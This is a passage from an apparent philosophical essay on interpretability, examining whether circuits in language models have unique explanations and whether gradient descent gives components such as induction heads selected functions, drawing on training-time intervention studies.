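The main study covers one family of fairly small models, one copying task and one kind of variation. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a shorter version on subject–verb agreement, where the model had to choose "is" or "are" after a distracting noun. The circuits again differed in structure but worked well across conditions. However, circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger. The positive control used tiny models built for the purpose, so it doesn't show that the procedure would detect every form of specialisation that arises naturally.

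Their method also treats a connection as the same at every position in the text, and does not test what happens inside components. A head could handle rare and common words through different combinations of its activations, and the tests would not reveal it. Connections also had a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, when tested on the condition they came from. This advantage disappeared when the researchers used zero ablation, and they attribute it to their usual ablation method. But zero ablation reduced the accuracy of the three largest models almost to nothing, which left little room for an advantage to appear.

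The circuits seem more like overlapping selections from one redundant mechanism than many complete copying mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits might vary: the discovery method may be unstable, several minimal circuits may describe one mechanism equally well, or the model may have several independent routes. Their evidence supports the first two and is only consistent with the third. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below half a per cent, so the rest of the model could not fully replace it.

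They compare the connections specific to one condition to the spandrels of Gould and Lewontin. The comparison is apt, but the specificity is a by-product of the discovery method. ACDC had to drop some of several interchangeable connections, and small differences between the texts determined which ones it kept. A spandrel of training would be a component that gradient descent produced without favouring it for any effect. Such components may well exist, but unstable lists of connections are not evidence of them, because ACDC would produce unstable lists even if gradient descent had favoured every connection for its effect.

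### Choosing between explanations, or keeping several

An explanation may not need to be unique to serve a practical purpose. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute about a method that searches for directions in activation space that match an algorithm. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that intervening on such directions can activate dormant pathways, which the model does not normally use, and so misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, among other things, that the explanations still predict and control behaviour.

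This is a reasonable defence if the purpose is clear and the explanation achieves it. An engineer who wants to increase copying can use any component that reliably does so, but removing copying altogether requires knowing about every backup. A circuit that was sufficient for increasing copying could therefore fail badly when the goal is to remove it.

Researchers who want a single explanation can add criteria. The most obvious criterion, preferring the smallest circuit, did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different account because it uses one extra neuron. They think it would help to use a stricter form of causal abstraction that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. They also discuss a proposal by Vilas and colleagues to test an explanation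 against several independent criteria. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting each circuit at least three times, keeping the connections that appear in most runs and testing each circuit under the other conditions.

These criteria can rule out many explanations, but more than one may remain. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks may sometimes be underdetermined in the same way.

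Another response is to describe the mechanism more coarsely. The 75 circuits differ in their individual connections but largely share the two steps of the induction circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the physiologist Denis Noble's view that no level of description in a complex system is privileged. They also discuss work by Hoel and colleagues on how a coarse description can sometimes capture a system's causal interactions better than a detailed one. Coarse scoring is still a problem, because it credits a circuit with connections it leaves out. A claim about heads need not specify the exact connections, but a claim that a particular list of connections is sufficient has to be tested using only that list.

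A description can also be too coarse. If researchers keep merging alternatives until one description fits every circuit, they may end up saying only that the network contains something that copies, which is close to the capacity they set out to explain. The two-step account of induction is more informative because it excludes other ways of copying, such as finding the earlier "cat" first and then moving on one position. An experimenter can test for the difference by changing what the first head passes forward, without deciding which of several interchangeable connections carries it.

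## Whether gradient descent selects components for their effects

An experimenter could show that a network copies using the two-step induction circuit without knowing why the circuit is there. On a selected-effects account, a head is for copying only if its past copying helps to explain why training produced or kept it. Gradient descent, which works by lowering the loss, produced the head. Philosophers disagree about whether gradient descent resembles natural selection closely enough to give the head a function.

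### The case for selection

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe training as a form of artificial selection. Configurations of weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist in a network, much as traits that improve fitness tend to persist in a population. They conclude that a configuration's function depends on its role in reducing the loss. The main difference is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. They think this doesn't matter, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

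This reply works better for whole networks than for their parts, because every component is trained toward the same goal, low loss. A selected-effects theorist also has to say which of an attention head's effects led training to keep it.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea defends a broader account that doesn't require anything to reproduce. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that Shea recognises three processes that can stabilise a disposition: natural selection, contributing to the survival of the individual that has it, and learning from feedback. If a rat keeps turning left in a maze because turning left has led to food, the behaviour is for finding food. Williams applies this account to language models, whose training provides feedback on every prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) had already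 made a similar argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

Shea's account mainly concerns the behaviour of a whole system. Garson's work on neural selection is the closest biological precedent for an account of its parts. People invented writing too recently for evolution to have shaped the brain for reading. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, note that the region people use to recognise written words may have evolved to represent faces and objects. Still, it seems natural to say that some structures in a reader's brain are for reading. Garson can explain this because he thinks brains select among synapses within a single lifetime, as when motor neurons compete for a muscle fibre. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes a related theory, neural group selection, in which the brain selects first among connections and then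 among groups of neurons.

Garson uses the term "neural construction" for cases where the brain builds or strengthens a connection without competition, and he holds that this process gives the connection no new function. The question for artificial neural networks is whether gradient descent selects components or merely constructs them.

### One network with one successor

Gradient descent keeps a single set of weights and overwrites it at every step. If we count the network after each step as the offspring of the one before, every network has exactly one offspring, whether it performs well or badly. No component can then help its network reproduce, which even Buller's weak theory requires, although that theory does not require rivals.

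Companies sometimes train several networks and release the best one. This is selection among whole networks, but if all of them contain induction heads, it can't explain why the released network has them.

Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, requires the members of a population to affect one another's prospects, so a single network on its own is not a population. If training a single network involves selection by this standard, the competitors must be parts of that network.

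A separate objection is that gradient descent uses derivatives to calculate which small change would lower the loss, then makes that change, without trying out changes and discarding the bad ones. Natural selection acts on variants that already exist. For example, some zebras have stripes, flies bite them less, and stripes spread.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) nevertheless counts gradient descent as cumulative selection. It compares the bias in gradient descent's changes to selective breeding, where people control the variation among offspring. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a breeder who wants woollier sheep influences the next lambs by breeding from some members of a flock and not others, whereas gradient descent has no population of networks to choose from.

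A better comparison is with a procedure that does try out changes. Suppose a program adds a small random number to every weight, keeps the changes if the loss falls, and otherwise undoes them. If the random numbers come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and *g* is the list of derivatives, with length |*g*|, the average move per trial is approximately:

−0.4 · σ · *g* / |*g*|

Gradient descent moves by −η · *g*, which is in the same direction as the average step of the trial-and-error procedure. Its steps shrink as the derivatives do, while the average trial-and-error step stays the same size. If trial and error can give functions to components, it would be odd if gradient descent, which moves in the same average direction without the failed trials, could not.

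A strict selected-effects theorist can still point out that gradient descent makes a change because of the effect it would have on the loss, whereas trial and error keeps a change because of the effect it has already had.

### Two signals and one target

A network with only two weights makes the difference clearer. Its output is

*y* = *u* · *a* + *v* · *b*

where *a* and *b* are signals and *u* and *v* are the weights on them. The target *t* is 1 if the next word is "sat" and 0 if it isn't. Suppose that *a* is 1 when "sat" followed the current word earlier in the text, and *b* is 1 when the text is about cats. The loss is *L* = ½(*y* − *t*)², so the derivatives are:

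∂*L*/∂*u* = (*y* − *t*) · *a*

∂*L*/∂*v* = (*y* − *t*) · *b*

Both weights start at 0, and the only training example has *a* = *b* = *t* = 1. The output is 0 and both derivatives are −1. With a step size of 0.5, one step raises each weight to 0.5. The output is now 1 and the loss is 0, so both derivatives are 0 and further training changes nothing.

Before that step, neither connection had ever affected the output, because both weights were 0, so nothing the connections had done can explain the step. A selected-effects theorist might treat the step as the counterpart of a mutation and look for selection in later steps, once the connections have effects. But here the weights stay at 0.5 because no later step changes them.

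The example also illustrates Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for. Suppose that on new texts only *a* tracks the target. If "sat" is the next word in a text about dogs, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the output is 0.5 when it should be 1. If "sat" is not the next word in a text about cats, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the output is 0.5 when it should be 0. Training kept the connection from *a*, which generally indicates "sat", but not because *a* is a general indicator, since it treated the connection from *b* in exactly the same way.

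Training on those two new texts separates the signals. The total loss becomes ½(*u* − 1)² + ½*v*², which is lowest only at *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. If training continues from 0.5 and 0.5 with the same step size, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, then 0.875 and 0.125. It is reasonable here to say that training favours *a* for tracking the target, because that is why one weight grows while the other shrinks. Adding a small red ball and a large green one to Sober's toy would separate size from colour in the same way. What training selects a component for, if it selects at all, therefore depends on the training data as well as on the loss.

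### Rivals for the same error

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) replies to the objection that training has no population. It argues that a large network begins with abundant variation in its random weights, and that gradient descent then amplifies the patterns of weights that reduce the error and diminishes the others. Baker and colleagues mention a related idea, the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which it is useful to start with diverse structures so that some of them contribute as learning proceeds.

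This would provide variation and differential retention without copying, which Garson's theory allows. But Garson also requires competition for a shared resource. The most plausible candidate for that resource is the remaining error. Both derivatives in the example contain the factor (*y* − *t*), so when one connection reduces the error, the other has less to correct.

Neither of the two training sets shows a full case of selection. On the single example, the signals compete for the same error but training treats them alike. On the separated texts, training treats them differently but they don't compete, because the derivative for *u* is *u* − 1 whatever the value of *v*. Training on all three examples together combines the two conditions. Starting from 0, with a step size of 0.2, the weights change as follows:

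| Steps | *u* | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The weight on the misleading signal, *v*, rises at first because it reduces the error on the example in which both signals are present. It falls once the other weight, *u*, has removed most of that error. If *u* were fixed at 0, *v* would settle at 0.5, so *v* falls because *u* grows. This is close to what happened in the kitten experiments that Garson discusses, where active connections drove out inactive ones.

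Real networks fit this pattern less neatly. Two heads that could both raise the logit of "sat" compete, but each of the two heads in the induction circuit is more useful when the other works. It is also unclear what the members of the population would be. Synapses are distinct objects, whereas a single weight can belong to a huge number of overlapping subnetworks. The work of Méloux and colleagues on XOR suggests that researchers could divide the same network in many ways, each giving a different set of competitors.

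Partnerships also raise the question of how a circuit gets started. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can't explain how a system first comes to have representations. Saying that selection favoured a state for guiding behaviour well assumes that something already used the state that way. A circuit with output *y* = *u* · *v* · *a*, in which one weight passes a signal to the other, has the same difficulty. If both weights are exactly 0, both derivatives are 0 and training never begins. If both start at 0.1 by chance, with *a* = *t* = 1, both derivatives are −0.099 and both weights grow. The first use of the signal is an accident, but training can then build on it. This explains how a simple circuit can get started, but leaves open whether such slight use is enough for representation.

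### What weight decay maintains

Without further pressure, a weight that no longer affects the loss keeps its value indefinitely. Many developers therefore add weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards 0. For each weight *w*, training then lowers *L* + (λ/2)*w*², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rule for each step becomes:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · (∂*L*/∂*w* + λ*w*)

If *w* makes no difference to *L*, each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.01, for example, it halves about every 69 steps. Training stops changing the weight only where the two terms in brackets cancel:

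∂*L*/∂*w* = −λ*w*

At such a point, the derivative of the loss *L* with respect to any nonzero weight *w* has the opposite sign to *w*. Moving *w* slightly further from 0 would therefore lower *L*.

In the single-example case with λ = 0.1, both weights settle at 1/(2 + λ), or about 0.476. The output is about 0.952, and at every step the remaining error raises the weights exactly as much as decay lowers them. If the weights stopped being beneficial, they would decay, so they no longer stay where they are merely because nothing changes them.

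Weight decay partly resembles the recent selection that Godfrey-Smith's account requires, since a weight shrinks once it stops helping. But weight decay acts on each weight separately and does not remove less successful variants from a population.

The condition is also local, because a derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change. Removing the connection altogether is a much larger change to the weights and might lower the loss.

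It applies to single weights, too, whereas an attention head in GPT-2 small has nearly 200,000. Multiplying each derivative by its weight and adding up the results for one head gives:

Σ *w* · ∂*L*/∂*w* = −λ Σ *w*²

The left-hand side is the rate at which *L* changes if someone scales up all the head's weights together. It is negative, so scaling them up slightly would lower the loss. But this doesn't show which of the head's effects is responsible. The induction heads in GPT-2 small supply both copied tokens and position information, and either could be what lowers the loss.

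Weight decay does not favour signals that will be reliable on new texts either. Without decay, training could leave a weight of 0.9 on the reliable signal and 0.1 on the misleading one, since these weights also give zero loss when both signals are 1. Decay would then strengthen the connection from the misleading signal by moving the weights towards equality, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given total.

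Finally, the equation holds only at equilibrium, and developers usually stop training large language models before they reach one. Developers also tend to reduce the step size towards the end of training, so many weights may have stopped near their final values only because the steps became small. AdamW, a common training method, also changes the equation because it rescales the derivatives and applies decay separately.

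### Functions that concern text and functions that concern the world

According to teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on its function. A state in a frog's brain might represent flies because it helped the frog's ancestors catch them. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, report Jerry Fodor's objection that if all the small, dark, flying things around the frogs were flies, the same history would also fit a state that represents small, dark, flying things. Shea's answer, as Williams presents it, is that the frogs' habit of snapping at these things survived because the things were flies, or food, not because they were small and dark. Baker and colleagues note that the debate about the frog continues.

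Language models raise the same problem, because what people write about the world closely matches how the world is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it for a while. A model that still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" gives a false answer but correctly predicts what people will write. This would count as a success in pre-training on next-word prediction, which does not penalize the most probable continuation for being false. Williams therefore concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text.

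Williams thinks, however, that models also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback can acquire the task of giving appropriate and truthful answers. In this method, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further training. Williams's reason is that people may prefer an answer for being true or helpful.

His own example suggests a difficulty, because raters who had not heard about Kraków either would prefer "Warsaw". Their feedback tracks the truth only as far as their beliefs do. This may still be enough for a function that concerns the world, since eating flies helped frogs survive even though they sometimes snapped at other things. But one would have to show that the truth of past answers, and not just their plausibility to the raters, influenced the weights. This is easier to show when an automatic check scores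 mathematical answers as right or wrong.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that even next-word training can favour components that track the world. Representing some physics, for example, would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. They also discuss Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate classifier used the model's activations to identify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited these activations, the model's predicted moves changed as expected. Tracking the board was apparently a means to predicting the next move, which was the model's training task.

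Training on text could therefore give a component a function that concerns something beyond the text. But Othello is a favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the board. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that its rules work like the grammar of a language, so the result is weaker evidence about things that text describes only partly. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière think that human feedback strengthens a model's connection to the world, but that some models can have such a connection in limited domains without feedback.

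### Other sources of meaning

Training may not be the only source of a model's functions. Cappelen and Dever list three other possible sources without choosing between them: the designers' intentions, whatever promotes the AI system's own survival, and the combined goals of the system and its human users. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes the first approach and argues that a language model has the function of giving true and relevant sentences because its programmers designed it to do so. The whole model could then have a function that concerns the world, whatever next-word training selected, but an induction head would not get one this way because the programmers didn't design it.

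In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that language models have mental content, but argues that their words can still be meaningful because those words belong to an existing language. He applies Millikan's theory of language, in which words have proper functions of their own. On this approach, "Warsaw" in a model's answer can refer to Warsaw even if no component has the function of representing the city. A meaningful output is therefore not evidence that training gave any component such a function.

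Many uses of "representation" in interpretability don't require a history of selection either. Baker and colleagues distinguish three, in which a state carries information, holds useful information in a usable format, or influences what the system does. Only some theories of the third kind also require a history of selection. On the others, intervening on Othello-GPT can show that it uses its record of the board, whether or not training counts as selection. But Baker and colleagues warn that the content researchers attribute to a state still depends on their hypotheses about the system's goals. Someone who rejects selected effects would need another basis, such as the task of predicting legal moves, for saying that the record is wrong when it doesn't match the board.

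Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on facts about the world or only on patterns in text. Researchers could adjust the activations so that the relations between them more closely match either the actual relations between countries and capitals or the words that most often occur together. These sometimes differ. For example, writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. If the first adjustment improved performance more, the model would be relying on the real relations. Williams would measure performance by whether answers became more probable for a model that had only learned to predict text, and by whether they became more accurate for one trained on human feedback.

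Chen and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment in 2023. When they pushed two models' activations for city names away from the values that indicated each city's true location, the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing the activations towards those values helped only slightly. Williams objects that neither model had received human feedback, so Chen and colleagues should have measured probability instead of accuracy. They also did not compare the effect with the effect of changing the word associations. Even with both corrections, the experiment would show only which relations the finished model uses. Whether to measure success by probability or accuracy would still depend on how the model was trained.

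## Testing claims about origin by intervening on training

No experiment on a finished network can show why training produced one of its components, but an experimenter can repeat the training with something changed. The weights *w* depend on the starting weights *w*₀, the training data *D* and the loss *L*:

*w* = Train(*w*₀, *D*, *L*)

An experimenter can train a network twice from the same starting weights, on the same texts in the same order, and change only one thing the second time. Biologists can't do the equivalent with evolution, such as rerunning the evolution of zebras without flies.

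If an induction head is there because it copies, the benefit of copying must have affected whether the head formed, or how soon or how strongly. Researchers have used three kinds of training-time intervention that bear on such claims:

- Block the component, or force it to behave in a certain way, while the rest of the network learns. This shows whether other capacities need the component in order to develop, and whether something else takes its place.
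- Change the training text so that copying helps more or less often. If the head forms sooner with more repetition and later with less, repetition helps to explain its origin.
- Keep the text but stop the loss from rewarding correct copying. If the head forms as usual, it is a by-product or is there because of some other effect.

A positive result would support Wright's claim that a part is there because of what it does, but it would not show that training selects components in Garson's sense, because selection in that sense also requires components to compete for a shared resource.

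### Blocking or forcing components during learning

Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond much more strongly to one class, such as cats, than to others. Researchers commonly use this selectivity to interpret neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need it by adding a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded selective neurons. Penalising them raised one network's accuracy on new images by more than 2 per cent. In another network, the penalty reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it almost to zero lowered that network's accuracy by about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

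A network can therefore learn to recognise cats without cat neurons. This undermines the inference that if a neuron responds to cats, training produced it because the network needed a cat neuron. The cat neurons in an ordinary network may still help it recognise cats, since the penalised network may have a functional equivalent that spreads the same information over many neurons.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used a similar penalty and got the opposite result. They trained versions of BERT, a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. Some of its attention heads come to link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. The new loss was

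*L* = *L*(blanks) + λ · Σ γ

where γ is the largest attention share between two related words and the sum runs over all such pairs. A positive λ suppresses this syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it.

In ordinary training, syntactic attention appeared abruptly as the loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, the model began to do well on a grammar test that required it to prefer acceptable sentences to unacceptable ones. When the researchers suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, this improvement did not occur. Promoting it throughout helped at first but made the model worse later. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at 100,000 steps than ordinary training did, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The researchers infer that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy early in training.

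Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for learning grammar. But their penalty discouraged heads from attending to related words for any reason, so the model may have failed at grammar because it could not combine information from the relevant words at all. The syntactic attention heads had also formed before the grammar scores rose, so the later improvement can't explain why they appeared, although it might help explain why they stayed.

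### Eight heads that could each learn to copy

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened directly on induction heads. They took the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control living neurons. Their method, clamping, fixes chosen activations at chosen values while the rest of the network continues to learn.

The model was a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. Its input was two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another picture of one of the two characters, for which it had to output the matching label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model had to find the matching picture and copy the label after it.

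Several heads in the second layer became induction heads. Ablating any one of them after training barely changed accuracy, except that removing Head 3 lowered it by about one percentage point. Yet Head 3 could reach 98 per cent accuracy with all the other second-layer heads switched off. Singh and colleagues then trained new networks with only one second-layer head active throughout. Each of the eight heads learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the full network.

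So some head had to match and copy, but no particular head was necessary. The benefit of copying explains why the network contained a copier, but not why Head 3 was the strongest. That was probably due to its starting weights, since Head 3 also learned fastest when it worked alone.

Singh and colleagues also suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the loss. In their experiment, however, Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest when it worked alone, so the other heads seem to have helped it. Heads do affect one another's prospects, as Garson requires, but here no head displaced all the others the way one motor neuron does on a muscle fibre.

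Clamping also showed why induction heads tend to appear suddenly. Passing information forward, finding the match and copying the result to the output are each of little use without the other two. A simple model is the loss ½(1 − *abc*)², where *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the three parts. The derivative with respect to *a* is −(1 − *abc*) · *bc*. If all three start at 0.1, the derivative's size is about 0.01, so *a* hardly changes. If *a* starts at 0.1 but *b* and *c* are already 1, the size is 0.9, about 90 times as large.

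The real network behaved similarly. When Singh and colleagues held the matching parts in their fully trained form from the start, the network learned to copy smoothly, without the usual plateau and sudden drop in the loss. Adding more characters to the training data slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, and adding more labels did the reverse.

Because the parts depend on one another, any selected effect of the earlier head has to include its contribution through the later one.

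### Tracing a head to its training text

The most detailed attempt to find what produced a particular head is *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026). It uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training sample counted for slightly more. Researchers normally use them to find the samples behind a model's answers. Chen, Luo and Pan instead ask which samples strengthened one component. For a training sample *z*, the formula is:

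influence(*z*) = −∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*f*

Every term concerns only the weights of the chosen head. ∇*L*(*z*) is how the loss on *z* changes with each weight, and ∇*f* is the same for the head's copying score *f*, which is its direct contribution to the logits of the right tokens in repeated random sequences. *H* measures how sharply the average loss curves as the weights move, which determines how far a small push will shift them. *H* is too large to calculate exactly, so the researchers use an approximation.

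Suppose the head had only one weight. Raising it lowers the loss on *z* at a rate of 0.4 and raises the copying score at a rate of 3, and the curvature is 2. The influence is then −(−0.4) × ½ × 3 = 0.6. If *z* counted for more in training by a small amount ε, the copying score would rise by about 0.6ε.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but the researchers apply it while heads are still forming. The formula also leaves out any effect a sample has on a head by changing other components. The scores are therefore only a guide to which samples matter, and retraining gives better evidence.

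Chen, Luo and Pan retrained the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For each, they identified the period in which its main induction head formed. In the smallest model this was between steps 1,000 and 1,999, and they scored the influence of all roughly one million samples in that period. They then either inserted extra copies of the most influential samples or discarded those samples' effects on the weights, changing at most about 10 per cent of the samples.

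Repeating the influential samples made the head form sooner, and removing them delayed or weakened it. Repeating or removing the same number of random samples had no comparable effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads, which perform the first step of the induction circuit.

The influential samples were full of repetition. They included XML and LaTeX files, program code, database entries and meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated many times. The formula chose them by their estimated effect on the head, so the experiment alone doesn't establish that repetition caused the effect. In a further test, the researchers added text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, regardless of its influence scores. The effect was weaker, so repetition of short sequences isn't the whole explanation. In another test, they used a language model to extract patterns from influential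 samples and write programs that generated artificial text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction scores of the four models by about 10 to 16 per cent, which suggests that the structure of the samples matters more than their subject.

### Why removing the best samples only delays the head

The models eventually reached similar induction scores whether the researchers removed or repeated the influential samples. This suggests that the pressure to copy comes from the training text as a whole.

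This fits the finding that the most influential tenth of the samples supplied up to half of the total positive influence. Removing that tenth would leave at least half of the influence. The head would then take at most twice as long to form, assuming that it forms once it has received a fixed total influence, that every step supplies an equal share, and that no samples work against it. In another test, the induction score still rose noticeably when a random 95 per cent of the samples were discarded. Influential samples were also spread evenly over the period the researchers examined, so the head's sudden appearance does not reflect a sudden arrival of useful text.

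Another, less interesting reason for the delay is that the researchers removed samples during only part of training, so the models later trained on ordinary text again. A stricter test would withhold the rewarding text throughout training.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did something close to this with a two-layer model of three million parameters. They estimated how strongly each token in the training text engaged the induction circuit, then changed how much the most relevant tokens counted towards the loss. They trained four models at each setting. When these tokens counted for nothing, almost no induction heads formed. When they counted four times as much as usual, the heads formed sooner and models often had three of them, instead of the one or two that form in ordinary training.

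The two studies are consistent if many pieces of text can each add some of the training pressure to form an induction head. Removing a few of them would then delay the head, and removing nearly all of them would prevent it from forming. Repetition in general therefore explains the head better than particular LaTeX files do. Attributing the head to those files would be wrong, much as it would be wrong to attribute zebras' stripes to particular flies.

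Chen, Luo and Pan think that the head appears when the model has seen enough tokens. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) casts some doubt on this. It reports that three models trained with different numbers of tokens per step all began to copy after around 38,000 steps, although they had seen different amounts of text by then. Perhaps the number of updates matters more than the amount of text. Experiments that keep the amount of text per step constant can't separate their effects.

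### Taking away the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed which predictions counted toward the loss without changing the text. When a pair of tokens recurred in a text, the loss ignored the second token of the repeated pair. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", for example, the second "sat" would not count, because an induction head could predict it from the first "cat sat". The model still received the ignored tokens as input. They named the method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

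They trained two models of about one billion parameters, one in the ordinary way and one with Hapax, which excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss. To check that the effect did not come simply from having fewer predictions to learn from, they trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the accuracy of each model on repeated random sequences was:

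| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% |
| Random tokens excluded | 93.5% |
| Tokens predictable by copying excluded | 13.3% |

In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent at some point, and they did so suddenly. In the Hapax model, only one head reached that score, and it did so gradually.

This is strong evidence that induction heads normally form because of what copying does to the loss. However, Hapax training penalised copying as well as removing the reward for it. When "cat" recurs at a position that still counts towards the loss, the next token can't be one that followed "cat" before, because the rule excludes those cases. A head that copied would be wrong every time. Two of the other results fit this. The Hapax model became worse at repeating natural text as training went on, and six of the ten heads that matched earlier text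 most strongly lowered the logit of the token they attended to, compared with two of the corresponding ten in the ordinary model.

An experimenter could remove the reward without adding a penalty by excluding every prediction made after a token that has occurred before, whatever comes next. This would exclude many more tokens, so the random control would have to exclude more too.

Some matching remained even when training no longer rewarded copying, and Şahin and colleagues suggest that part of it is a by-product. Heads that attend to the previous token are useful for other tasks, such as joining pieces of words, and later heads may pick up the information they pass on. To test this, the researchers inserted the output of an early layer from a partly trained model into a copy of the model that still had its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122,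 and the heads that responded most were also among the strongest matchers at the end of ordinary training. A weak tendency to match earlier text may therefore exist before training rewards it, and training that rewards copying then builds on it.

### Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Chen, Luo and Pan say their experiments provide direct causal evidence of a link between the two. When they repeated the influential samples, induction scores and in-context learning both improved, and when they removed the samples, both got worse.

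The text could have affected in-context learning without going through the induction heads, because repetitive text gives every component practice in using earlier tokens. Changing the text is therefore not an intervention on the heads in Woodward's sense. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible, and their random samples don't rule them out, because those samples contain less of the relevant structure.

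Other components also contribute. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports ablations in eight small models. Ablating the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in some models but had weak or no reliable effects in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP block in the same layer, which processes each position separately, often did as much damage or more. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, ablating the MLP block reduced performance by 2.16, while ablating the head reduced it by 1.41.

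A better experiment would combine a change to the training text with clamping. One could train some models on ordinary text and others on text with extra repetition, and hold the output of every induction head at zero in half of each group. If extra repetition still improved in-context learning in the clamped models, it must have done so by another route. If the improvement disappeared, that would support the claim that repetition improves in-context learning through induction heads.

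The meaning of "in-context learning" also matters. Chen, Luo and Pan measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had done. Many other researchers use the term for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two measures in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They also studied function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding this output to the model's activations can make it perform the task without any examples.

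Heads that score high as induction heads also tend to score fairly high as function-vector heads, and vice versa, so Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating function-vector heads substantially reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples, while ablating induction heads reduced it about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating induction heads had the larger effect on the difference in loss between early and late tokens in all but the smallest models, although the two effects became closer as models grew.

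Induction heads can still be essential for tasks that depend closely on earlier patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which models had to learn to predict artificial token sequences from the prompt. Ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models.

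The Hapax model provides a training-time test. Şahin and colleagues gave it 34 tasks that were not simply copying from the prompt, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". It averaged 19.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. In some tasks the right answer happened to appear among the examples, so a model could copy it. When the examples left out the answer, the Hapax model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. Both models became able to do such tasks at about the same point in training.

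The experiment shows that learning from examples can develop without the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. It can't show that such learning needs no induction heads at all, because these models were fairly poor at the tasks, the main comparison used one run of each kind, and Hapax weakened copying without eliminating it. On the older measure, the Hapax model appeared to get worse during training, but it did at least as well as the ordinary model on tokens that copying could not predict, so the older measure mainly reflects copying.

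Overall, the evidence favours a narrower version of Olsson and colleagues' claim. Induction heads contribute a great deal to using repetition in earlier text, but in larger models they contribute much less to learning a new task from examples.

### Heads that change roles

A component's role can change during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and that these heads' induction scores fell as they came to encode tasks. The researchers saw no head change in the opposite direction and speculate that copying helps a network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

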